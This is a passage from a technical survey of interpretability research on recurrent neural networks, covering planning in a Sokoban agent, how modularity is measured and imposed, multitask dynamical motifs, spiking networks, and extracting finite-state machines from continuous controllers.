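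A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the hidden state. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases and pushed the box along the long route in 56 to 81 per cent. Random patterns of similar size had the same effect in about 30 per cent of cases for the agent and 4 to 32 per cent for the box, so disruption alone explains some of the successes but not most.

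Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on harder levels not designed for the purpose. Their box probe predicted over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead, but edits based on it produced the intended push only 49.3 per cent of the time on average. The rate rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. Part of the difference arises because edits that would obviously trap a box tend to have no effect on the network's moves.

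They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search, meaning that it doesn't generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. They had found no sign that it considered several plans at once, and no measure of a plan's value. A later analysis of the weights changed the first of these findings.

### Channels that mark future pushes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels and could read many of them without a probe. In a box-right channel, for example, a strong value on a square means the agent will later push a box right from that square. Twenty channels mark pushes in this way, ten mark the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight hold the next action, and 21 are unlabeled because nobody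 could work out what they do.

Single channels are not always readable, because separate functions can lie along directions that match no individual unit, as with the two fading memories in the first section. This network's gates multiply each channel separately, which may have favoured aligning functions with single channels.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over and then passes it to a short-term channel.

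### A short path on a small grid

A nine-square puzzle is enough to show how the network builds a plan from these channels. Suppose the box must stay within these squares and the agent can reach any position it needs to push from.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | box | floor | wall |
| 2 | floor | wall | floor |
| 3 | floor | floor | target |

Kernels that take the board as input start paths at both the box and the target. On the box's square, a1, they activate the down and right channels. Near the target, c3, they activate the right channel on b3 and the down channel on c2, since either push would put a box on the target.

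Plan-extension kernels then lengthen each path one square at a time. A forward kernel in a right channel copies activity one square to the right, where a box would be after being pushed right. So right on a1 spreads to b1, and likewise down on a1 spreads to a2. Backward kernels copy activity in the opposite direction, so right on b3 spreads to a3. These kernels encode where a pushed box goes, although nobody gave the network that rule.

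Other kernels let a path turn by passing activity from one direction's channels to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it. In the puzzle, the forward path goes down through a2 to a3, turns right, and joins the path from the target. The completed plan is down, down, right, right.

The route along the top doesn't work because pushing the box right from b1 would move it into the wall on c1. The network puts negative values on walls, and the backward kernel copies the negative value from c1 to b1 and then to a1. The same copying that extends good paths thus removes this bad one. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking.

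The down and right channels also compete directly on a1, because each direction's short-term channels strengthen themselves and suppress those of the other directions. Down has more support, so its channels shut off those for right. Another kernel copies the downward push into an agent-down channel, at the square above the box, where the agent has to stand to make the push. Four channels then pick out the next move on the agent's square, and four more spread it over the whole board for the final network to use.

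The extension pattern is clear when Taufeeque and colleagues average many kernels, but most individual kernels are shifted or include an extra square or two.

### Tests of the explanation

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should hurt performance more than erasing the memory of the other channels. At each step, Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's previous values to zero and had the network recompute the channel from the current observation, so it carried nothing over from earlier steps. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 per cent, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

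This is good evidence that the path channels carry most of the long-term memory. It doesn't measure everything the other channels do, because the network can recompute their values within the same move. The 21 unlabelled channels could therefore do important work that doesn't involve memory.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels on 10,000 moves to make the agent take a different action. Edits to the two groups of next-action channels succeeded 99.7 and 98.9 per cent of the time, which is unsurprising because these channels come just before the output. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, and edits to the agent channels 53.2 per cent. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves on which it was pushing one.

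For comparison, the 2024 probes scored 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes found a representation that predicts behaviour rather than the one that causes it. The agent scores support this, but the two box scores are close and their error ranges overlap.

Two further experiments tested steps in the procedure. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels between the down and right channels left both routes active. In another level, making the values on wall squares positive caused the network to plan a path through the wall. The same change prevented pruning in 85.1 per cent of cases tried in long-term channels, but in only 48.9 per cent in short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

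The results above come from one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more with different random seeds and used an automatic method to label their channels. The four had similar numbers of path channels and the same extension pattern in their averaged kernels, and most also had the competition pattern. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones in the original network. All five networks share one architecture and one game. The procedure seems to be a stable solution for that architecture, but a different architecture might learn another procedure.

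The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to a second and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't know what triggers the switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change which plan the agent chooses, for no apparent reason.

### Spreading, competition and a race

So far the explanation has been modular, because it assigns jobs to channels and kernels. But no single part assembles the plan and hands it to the next. The plan forms as activity spreads across the board and competes, and these processes also have a dynamical description. Two copies of the one-unit network can model the competition on a1, with x for down and y for right:

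x(t+1) = tanh(1.5x(t) − y(t))
y(t+1) = tanh(1.5y(t) − x(t))

The weights are illustrative, and the real network also has gates. This system has two attractors, one with x near 0.99 and y near −0.99 and the other with the values reversed, and a saddle between them at zero. If x starts at 0.55 and y at 0.45, they reach about 0.91 and −0.90 after four steps, so a small initial advantage becomes a clear choice. Without the two cross terms, both would settle at about 0.86 and both directions would stay active, as they did when Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels between the channels.

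The dynamical description also helps explain why the network fails on large boards. It trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its path activity fades before the two ends meet. If each square passed on 80 per cent of its activity, for example, only 3.5 per cent would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the share passed on to 96 per cent, leaving 54 per cent after the same 15 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 would raise it to 112 per cent, so activity would grow with distance, and even a mistaken path could spread and persist.

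Something similar happened in the real network. Taufeeque and colleagues first replaced the final network, which accepts only one size of board, with a small probe that reads the next action. They then multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level it had previously failed. Their main text gives the factor as 1.4, but in their detailed account they report that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop on such a level, with chaotic activity elsewhere. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. An engineer relying only on the modular description, a list of parts with separate jobs, would have been misled into scaling exactly those kernels.

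The network's preference for short routes is another example. It does not seem to come from a part of the network that measures each path and selects the shortest. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by writing two unfinished paths into the starting hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left before the target. The network chose the longer path, because it approached the target in a straight line and arrived with stronger activity. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter had two, the network chose the shorter one.

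A short path normally wins because the activity spreading from its two ends meets sooner. Like the slowdown of Faith's shared computer, this preference is a by-product, here of how fast activity spreads. A module that measured length would have chosen the shorter path both times.

The path channels are still representations. They carry information about pushes that haven't happened yet, and later parts of the network use that information, so they pass Bechtel's test. They also stand in for something absent, which Clark and Toribio thought long-range planning required.

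Whether the network plans depends on the definition. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. The network clearly meets the first and third conditions. For the second, the extension kernels predict where a box will go, and negative values rule out impossible pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues also compare path activity to an internal estimate of value. The race is evidence against taking this literally, since the longer path would have incurred a larger penalty, and they acknowledge that the activity doesn't track the penalty for each step.

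### Whether another explanation would fit as well

Even if an explanation passes all these tests, other explanations might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this problem in networks small enough that they could check a very large number of candidate explanations. Their first example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One procedure for XOR is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". The two procedures always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

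The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still give every right answer when the rest is removed. On average, each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways that matched their activity. The researchers then took two candidate algorithms and searched for units that responded to interventions as each algorithm's variables would. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

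As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. If this many incompatible accounts can meet the standards of interpretability, meeting those standards doesn't show that an account is the right one.

The Sokoban explanation is open to this objection. Twenty channels mark box pushes in only four directions, so several different subsets of these channels might be enough to produce the same moves. The same activity might also fit different descriptions of the algorithm, for instance as a list of intended pushes or as a rough score for each push.

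Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatist can say that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts behaviour and lets people control it. The path-channel account does both, at least for individual pushes. This is a good reply as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter. If they predict different behaviour on an unfamiliar level, an interpreter has to choose between them.

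A second reply is to set a stricter standard for explanations. An explanation might have to account for all of a network's states and justify any omissions, or pass several kinds of test at once. The Sokoban analysis does fairly well on the range of tests, which includes erased memories, edited channels, deleted weights and new training runs. It isn't yet complete, because 21 channels still have no label.

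The results might also be peculiar to tiny networks that learn trivial tasks. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained one network on more logic gates, up to four. The Sokoban network trained on 900,000 levels, which should rule out many explanations, but it is also vastly larger, which should allow more of them. Nobody can enumerate its circuits to see which effect is larger.

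Some explanations that seem to compete may describe the same mechanism implemented by different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a sequence-copying task. The circuits looked different when the words were more or less common. Yet connections specific to common words also helped with rare ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that used two separate mechanisms.

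This doesn't always happen. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative circuits are common when a language model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. It also finds that two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and substituting their activity from another input, give completely conflicting results for the same neurons. The Sokoban ablation also used zeros, so it would be worth repeating with substituted values.

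An experiment may establish some claims about a mechanism without settling all the others. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were always right. To find which hidden units carried the answer, they transplanted the activity of different sets of units from one input to another. The smallest set that worked more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so perfect performance didn't determine the mechanism.

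Interventions can still establish limited facts about it. Let D be the information that each intervention provides, on average, for telling the actual mechanism apart from the nearest one that would make a claim false. If D is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, an experiment with error rate α needs on average at least

log(1/α)/D

interventions. With an error rate of 5 per cent and a D of 0.1, this is about 30. An interpreter can establish in this way that some set of at most three units carries the answer, even if several such sets exist.

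Claims about the Sokoban network differ in how many alternative explanations an interpreter has to rule out. An interpreter can test directly whether raising a box-right channel on a given square makes the agent push the box right, and the result holds whatever else the network contains. To show that the network searches from both ends of a path, an interpreter has to rule out every other procedure that would produce the same spreading activity, and nobody has listed those procedures.

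## Modules that form in training and modules that training imposes

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the Sokoban network's channels by hand, which would take too long for a large policy. If training tends to produce groups of units with separate jobs, researchers could find the groups automatically and work out what each one does. They have looked for such groups in networks trained in the usual way, and have also changed the training to make groups more likely to form.

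### Measuring modularity

The standard measure of structural modularity, Q, compares the strength of the connections inside a set of proposed modules with the strength that chance would put there:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, ignoring its sign and direction. The total strength of unit i's connections is kᵢ, and m is the total for the whole network. The last factor is 1 if i and j are in the same module and 0 if they aren't. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the random baseline, the average strength between i and j if someone rewired the network at random but kept each unit's total the same.

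Suppose six units form two triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, and one more connection joins unit 3 to unit 4. All seven connections have strength 1. If each triangle is a module, each contains 3/7 of the total strength, while random rewiring would put 1/4 of it there, so Q = 2(3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Grouping units 1, 3 and 5 in one module and units 2, 4 and 6 in the other gives a Q of about −0.21. Putting all six units in one module gives exactly 0.

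A positive Q is weak evidence of modules by itself, because researchers usually search for the grouping with the highest Q. A ring of six units has no natural modules, but cutting it into two arcs of three gives a Q of about 0.17. A fairer test is to compare the network's Q with the Q that the same search finds in shuffled copies of it.

Layered networks cause a further problem. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found that a standard search for high Q often cuts a single pathway into pieces that don't span enough layers. They therefore use two other measures. The isolation of a module is the strength of its internal connections divided by the strength of all connections that touch it, which is 3/4 for each triangle in the example. (A module containing the whole network would be perfectly isolated, so they score that case as 0.)

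Their other measure is the agreement between wiring clusters and activity clusters. They correlate the activity of every pair of units, group the units by these correlations, and compare the result with the grouping based on weights. The adjusted Rand index counts the pairs of units that both groupings put together or both separate, and corrects for chance. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the activity clusters in the example were {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, the index would be about 0.32, because one misplaced unit lowers it a lot in a network this small.

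Checking whether wiring and activity agree would expose the duplicated network from the first section, whose two copies are perfectly isolated but always equally active. However, units can be active together just because they receive similar inputs, so an interpreter still has to intervene on a cluster to find out whether it has its own function.

### Whether ordinary training produces modules

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) calculated the share of connection strength that leaves each group of units in image classifiers. They then compared the trained networks with copies in which they had shuffled each layer's weights, to control for the possibility that a few very strong weights produce clusters by chance.

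In one test they trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, pruned away 90 per cent of the weights and divided the units into ten groups. On average, about 71 per cent of a group's connection strength linked it to other groups, compared with 74 per cent in the shuffled copies. The effect was small but reliable, since each network was more clustered than all 320 of its shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes such networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

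The pruning was an extra step, and the evidence is weaker without it. Of ten smaller digit classifiers that Filan and colleagues didn't prune, only two were more clustered than all their shuffled copies. Results also varied with the architecture and the penalties used in training, although six large classifiers trained by other researchers were all more clustered than expected.

Clustering also depended on the task. Filan and colleagues trained some networks on images of two digits side by side, where the right answer was the last digit of their sum. Relative to shuffled copies, these networks were more clustered than networks trained on pairs of matching digits, where reading one digit is enough. This suggests that clusters form when a network can process parts of its input separately, but the measurement doesn't show what each cluster does.

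Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules by function. They froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that kept or deleted each weight, with a penalty for every weight kept. A mask learned on one subtask keeps roughly the weights that the subtask needs.

In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to calculate both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. The networks learned addition separately for each sum, whereas a programmer would write one routine and use it twice. After the researchers deleted the weights needed for the first sum, a recurrent network got that sum right 2 per cent of the time and the other sum 100 per cent of the time. A feedforward network, which has no memory, got the first sum right 20 per cent of the time and the other 94 per cent.

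In another experiment, networks either added or multiplied the same two numbers, depending on a signal. The two operations shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. These networks do have functional modules, but an interpreter who found the weights for a + b would be wrong to assume that they handled every addition.

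Later work has found that pressure to use few connections strongly affects whether modules form. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained one feedforward network on five calculations, such as a + b, ab and a(a + b). They deleted each weight in turn, measured the effect on each calculation, and scored how far the important weights' influence was concentrated on particular calculations. In the last hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 after ordinary training and 0.883 with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. The first layer stayed largely shared among the calculations.

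Shi and colleagues then kept only the weights that mattered most for one calculation. In the penalised networks, that calculation survived almost intact while the others got worse, but in the unpenalised networks it survived only partly. The penalty therefore did more than make existing modules easier to see.

Trained policies are less well studied. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that recurrent agents encoded their past and future positions in overlapping groups of units, which became more distinct at longer time horizons. This evidence comes from predicting positions from the units' activity, without altering it. The agents were also trained to predict position, and without that extra objective, position could not be predicted from their activity better than chance. Ordinary training thus produces some specialisation, but interpreters can't rely on it to produce cleanly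 separated groups of units.

### Networks trained on many tasks

Interpreters can look for modules in a network that has learned several tasks by damaging one part and checking which tasks get worse. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals, such as remembering a direction or choosing the stronger of two signals. They found clusters of units specialised for particular tasks, and deleting a cluster mainly impaired those tasks.

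The clusters depended on the activation function, which turns a unit's input into its output. They appeared with softplus, whose output is never negative, but not with tanh, whose output can have either sign. A likely reason is that a softplus unit's output can stay near zero throughout a task, and there it barely changes with small changes in input. A tanh unit is most sensitive to its input when its output is zero, so it's hard to stop it from contributing to a task.

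Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, asked whether tanh networks have modules that don't line up with units. They used two tasks from Yang's set that have little in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They multiplied the hidden state h by a matrix M and divided the result into three blocks, one for each task and one for everything else. They trained M so that each task's block was enough to produce that task's correct output. Then they set one block to zero at every time step, converted the result back with the inverse of M, and measured performance on both tasks.

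If M can only reorder the units, the method is the usual search for specialised units. Letting M rotate the state space as well means that a module can be a set of directions that each involve many units. The least restricted version also allows directions that aren't at right angles. Saha and colleagues scored how selectively each deletion harmed its own task and not the other. For the tanh network, the score was 0.00 when they grouped units by how much their activity varied in each task, and 0.08 with the best reordering they found. It rose to 0.37 with rotations and 0.47 with the least restricted matrices.

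This is a larger version of the two fading memories in the first section, which were separate even though each unit took part in both. The separation in the tanh network is only partial. In the softplus network, the scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, and even the simple grouping of units did well. A more flexible search will tend to find more separation, whether or not training produced it. Testing the deletions on new trials guards against overfitting, but it would also help to know how well the method separates two tasks in a network with random recurrent weights.

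### Motifs as parts of state space

In 2024 Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo described multitask networks in terms of dynamical motifs, patterns of movement through state space that carry out a particular computation. Examples include attractors, rotations and the boundaries between two choices. Their networks reused motifs across tasks. For instance, several tasks require remembering a direction, and the networks used the same ring of resting points to store it in all of them. When the units' outputs couldn't be negative, clusters of units implemented the motifs, so a motif can sometimes also be a part of the wiring.

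A motif depends on the input as well as on the weights. For example, the one-unit network from the first section can store a bit when its input is zero but not when its input is −0.6. If one task holds the input at zero and another holds it at −0.6, the memory exists only during the first task, even though no connection has changed. If two tasks both hold the input at zero, but one requires the stored bit as its answer and the other requires the opposite, they use the same two attractors and differ only in how the network maps them to an output.

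A motif can also lie along directions that match no individual unit, as the two fading memories do. Such a motif is a part in the sense that it performs one function in several tasks, but nobody could outline it on a wiring diagram.

Driscoll and colleagues identified motifs largely through fixed points. Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, looks for reuse by tracing disturbances instead. A small disturbance δh to the hidden state follows

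δh(t+1) = J(t) δh(t),

where J(t) is the Jacobian matrix of the network's update at time t. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect of a disturbance at time s on the state at any later time t. The Green's operator is the collection of these effects for all pairs of times. If two tasks reuse a computation, disturbances should have similar effects in both.

The advantage of this approach is that a recording of undisturbed activity can miss a connection altogether. Hazelden gives an example with two variables, which we can fill in with illustrative numbers:

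x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + cy(t)
y(t+1) = 0.5y(t)

If y starts at zero, it stays there, and x follows the same path whatever the value of c. The eigenvalues don't depend on c either. But if c is 0.4, raising y by 1 raises x by 0.4 after one step and 0.56 after two, while if c is zero, raising y has no effect on x.

Hazelden applied the method to a 256-unit network trained on Driscoll's 15 tasks and checked how often pairs of task conditions known to share a motif scored as more similar than pairs that don't. They did so 92 per cent of the time with the Green's operator and 85 per cent with correlations between units' activity. A simpler measure, based on how much each unit's activity varies in each task, reached 94 per cent. When Hazelden shuffled the motif labels but kept the timing of each task's stages, the operator still scored 81 per cent, so timing accounts for much of its accuracy.

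The operator is therefore more useful for showing where and when a disturbance matters than for finding shared motifs. It isn't the best way to find them, and Hazelden doesn't claim that it is. In a task that requires remembering a direction, 35 per cent of the response (measured as squared size) came long after the disturbance, compared with under 2 per cent in a task that requires an immediate reaction. Before training, both figures were about 0.05 per cent. The method covers only small disturbances, and the organisation it finds differs from one trained network to another.

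Shared motifs can also cause problems during training. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) analyses what gradient descent does as a network passes through a bifurcation. A small weight change affects the network's state, and each time step multiplies that effect by the slope of the update and then adds a new contribution. If the slope is 0.5 and each contribution is 1, the effect levels off at 2. At many bifurcations the slope reaches 1, and the effect after 25 steps is 25. The direction involved in the bifurcation can then dominate the gradient.

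For a while, training mostly moves the network in that one direction. Tasks that benefit improve quickly, and others may stall or get worse. Hazelden and Shea-Brown used this idea to predict which parts of a two-part task would improve or worsen near isolated bifurcations, and got the main changes right. Motifs therefore don't form independently, which is another reason not to expect them to end up in separate groups of units.

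### One agent that catches objects and balances a pole

The strongest case of reuse comes from a later version of Beer's circle-catching agent. In *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, Candadai and Izquierdo (2018) evolved an agent with the same kind of body and seven rays to do two tasks. In one, it catches falling circles and avoids falling lines. In the other, it moves from side to side to balance a pole attached to its centre. Its rays detect both the pole and the falling objects, and no signal indicates which task it faces.

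The best agent had only two interneurons and scored 95.8 per cent at catching and avoiding and 95.4 per cent at balancing poles. In separate runs, the smallest networks that could do either task alone also had two interneurons. The agent therefore can't have one interneuron for each task, unless evolution missed a one-interneuron solution. The tasks are also different, since agents evolved only to balance poles were no better than random at catching, and those evolved only to catch were barely better than random at balancing.

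Candadai and Izquierdo next held the agent's sensory input fixed at values from each task. In every case, the interneurons had a single resting point, or attractor. The agent also reused some of these attractors, which were in the same place for both tasks, while others occurred in only one.

When the agent was then free to move, its interneurons and motor neurons went through virtually identical activity during one phase of circle-catching and one phase of pole-balancing. Yet the agent behaved differently in the two phases, keeping the circle at the edge of its view, on the first ray, and the pole near the centre, around the third. The difference came from earlier movements, which had put the circle and the pole in different positions.

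An interpreter who recorded only the interneurons during this phase couldn't tell which task the agent was doing. Searching for modules inside the network couldn't reveal it either, because the difference lies in the position of the body relative to the object. The interneurons have an identifiable function, which is to keep something lined up with one ray, and the environment determines which task this serves. The evidence comes from a single agent, the best of 100 runs, and a network with two interneurons has little capacity for separate modules. This example shows that a policy can have two behaviours without a module for each, but larger networks may well have separate modules.

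### Penalising long connections

If ordinary training doesn't reliably produce modules, researchers can change the training. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden unit one of ten random labels, then weakened the starting weights between units with different labels and strengthened those between units with the same label. Feedforward networks trained from these weights ended up more clustered and lost no accuracy, though the method worked much less well for convolutional networks. Because the labels were random, an interpreter can't infer from the method what the resulting groups do.

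Soligo and colleagues wanted modules with identifiable functions in policy networks. They placed every unit on a plane, with one row per layer, and added a penalty to the training objective:

L = λ Σ log(1 + (dᵢⱼ − dₛ)|wᵢⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between two units, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The constant dₛ adjusts how much a connection's length matters compared with its size. For a weight of 1, the penalty is about 0.69 if dᵢⱼ − dₛ is 1 and 1.39 if it is 3. The logarithm also penalizes two weights of 1 more than a single weight of 2, which favors a few strong connections. Periodically, the algorithm swaps units within a layer if this lowers the penalty, so units that work together tend to end up close together.

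The policies had two hidden layers of 32 units and acted in three small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to choose the correct key from two and reach it. In the others, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, in two or three dimensions. As the penalty increased, the networks split into one module for each axis of movement. In the obstacle worlds, the modules eventually became completely independent. In the key world, both modules kept using the input that identified the correct key, because both needed it.

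To test what the modules do, Soligo and colleagues set all of a module's weights to −50. This cut forward and backward moves by 83 per cent in one network, and up and down moves by 95 per cent in another. These reductions are less informative than they sound, because if a module includes the connections to the outputs for its own axis, large negative weights will suppress those actions almost regardless of what the hidden units were doing. A more informative result is that in the obstacle worlds the agent succeeded less often, but its remaining actions were no more likely to end in failure.

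Reversing the signs of a module's weights is a better test, because the module can still produce actions. In a key-world network, up and down moves led to 37 successes for every failure before the reversal and 103 failures for every success after it. The module evidently determined the direction of movement along its axis, rather than merely allowing movement.

At the penalty strength where modules appeared, the average return fell by 11.4 per cent in the two-dimensional obstacle world, 12.5 per cent in the three-dimensional one and 0.8 per cent in the key world. The resulting networks had at least about 90 per cent fewer parameters, so they need less computation to run and are easier to interpret.

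The tasks also made these modules easy to find. The agent receives each object's position as separate coordinates, and each action moves the agent along one axis, so the inputs and outputs already divide by axis. Csordás and colleagues found that networks are more likely to use separate weights when their inputs and outputs are separate. A policy that received the grid as an image, or had to plan a route around walls, might not split in the same way. In the video game Pong, where the player moves along only one axis, the same method produced a single module.

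Training can also separate the units' activity directly. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes a recurrent network trained to separate two chaotic signals while keeping the mutual information between two groups of its units low. The groups' activity became clearly distinct, with a Q of 0.375 calculated from correlations. This was only a rough guide to separate function, because the groups' connections to the two outputs specialised much less, reaching 0.17 on an index that was 0.02 without the extra objective.

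### Separation in spiking networks

Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026), in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether modules improve the performance of spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses instead of continuous values. They assigned the units to modules in advance: a controller that receives the observations, one module for each action, and in some networks two "latent" modules intended to hold internal state. The network is most likely to choose the action whose module receives the most activity.

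The researchers compared three degrees of separation. With partial separation, a few connections between modules existed from the start, and learning could change them freely. With full separation, the only connections between modules were those from the controller. In the learned version, an extra term in the learning rule weakened connections between modules and strengthened those within them. Even in this version, the researchers had decided which unit belonged to which module, so training determined only how strongly the modules were separated.

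The first test was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The table gives the average return over training for four neuron models. The flow model is a simplified version without spikes.

| Neuron model | Learned | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 357 | 336 | 388 |
| Branching | 204 | 117 | 201 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 168 | 103 | 196 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 276 | 194 | 271 |

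Learned separation clearly beat partial separation in the three spiking models. In the flow model, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17), and all 20 partially separated networks solved the task, compared with 15 of those with learned separation. Full separation did about as well as learned separation, except in the quadratic model, where it did better. So separation helped the spiking networks, but it didn't have to be learned.

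Ramavarapu and colleagues then replaced the feedforward network that chose actions in an existing design with the action modules. This raised the average return on CartPole by 25 to 45 points. On LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, it raised the final return by 36 to 41 points, and all three degrees of separation did about equally well. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, the new networks only matched the old one, and full separation worked best. The modular networks also had recurrent connections, which the original lacked. Since the degree of separation hardly mattered on LunarLander, the improvement there may come more from recurrence than from modularity.

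The latent modules did not work as their designers intended. When Ramavarapu and colleagues cut the modules' outgoing connections in the trained CartPole networks, the return changed little in most cases and improved in some. But disconnecting the modules entirely lowered the return in every group of networks, by 31 to 287 points.

The return collapsed when the latent modules were removed because each neuron divides a fixed amount of output among its targets. Without the latent modules, all of the controller's activity went to the action modules, which had learned to work with less. The latent modules had been diverting the rest. Someone who saw only the collapse might have concluded that they stored something important.

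### What imposed modules leave open

Imposing modules shows that a modular policy exists for a task and how much lower its return is, but not that a policy trained without the modularity penalty has the same parts. A penalty changes which solution training finds. With one, Qian and Pehlevan obtained a network that stored memories in oscillations instead of attractors. In Soligo and colleagues' obstacle worlds, the modular and ordinary policies differ in return by over 11 per cent, so they must sometimes behave differently. In the key world their returns are nearly equal, but policies with equal returns can still differ internally. He and colleagues' 30 networks all performed perfectly, though the number of units carrying the answer varied.

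An interpreter could use Saha and colleagues' method to look for the axis modules in an ordinary grid-world policy, searching its hidden units for one set of directions that controls horizontal movement and another that controls vertical movement. If disabling each set impaired only one kind of movement, the policy would have the same division in state space but not in its wiring. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the policy might have no such modules or the search might have missed them.

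A modular network can still suggest what to look for. Soligo and colleagues' sparse Pong policy had strong connections from the input for the opponent's position. The opponent follows the ball, so its position is a useful clue to the ball's until someone changes how the opponent plays. Other researchers had already observed this weakness in Pong policies. When Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the observations and retrained the policy, it did only slightly worse. The equivalent check for a policy already trained without the penalty is to move the opponent but not the ball and see whether the policy's actions change.

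## Finite-state machines extracted from continuous controllers

Researchers can describe a policy as a finite-state machine without assigning jobs to separate groups of units. They divide the policy's state space into regions, treat each region as one state, and write a table that gives the action and next state for each state and input. A person can read this table, and software can check it exhaustively. But a recurrent policy's hidden state varies continuously, and the table treats all points in a region as the same, so it is accurate only if the differences between those points never affect what the policy does later.

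### Pulses to a single unit

The one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + o(t)) looks like an easy case because, with no input, it has attractors at about 0.958 and −0.958. If an interpreter starts it at the upper attractor and sends a single pulse of −1.5, the state drops to 0.39 and then climbs back through 0.66 and 0.86. The interpreter might conclude that the unit is a two-state machine (high and low) and that a pulse of −1.5 changes neither state.

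A second pulse can prove this wrong, depending on when it arrives.

| Quiet steps between the pulses | State before the second pulse | State after it | Where the unit settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | −0.61 | low |
| 1 | 0.66 | −0.19 | low |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.23 | high |

A pulse takes the state below zero whenever h is below 0.75, because 2h − 1.5 is then negative. The first pulse leaves the unit below 0.75 for a short time, and the two-state machine does not represent this.

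The interpreter could add states that count the quiet steps since the last pulse. This larger machine is right for every pair of pulses, but wrong for three pulses with two quiet steps between each. The second pulse leaves the unit at 0.23 instead of 0.39, so the unit has climbed only to 0.69 when the third pulse arrives and flips it. With at least three quiet steps between pulses, the original two-state machine is right for any number of pulses, because a unit that is between 0.93 and 0.958 when a pulse arrives returns to that range before the next one.

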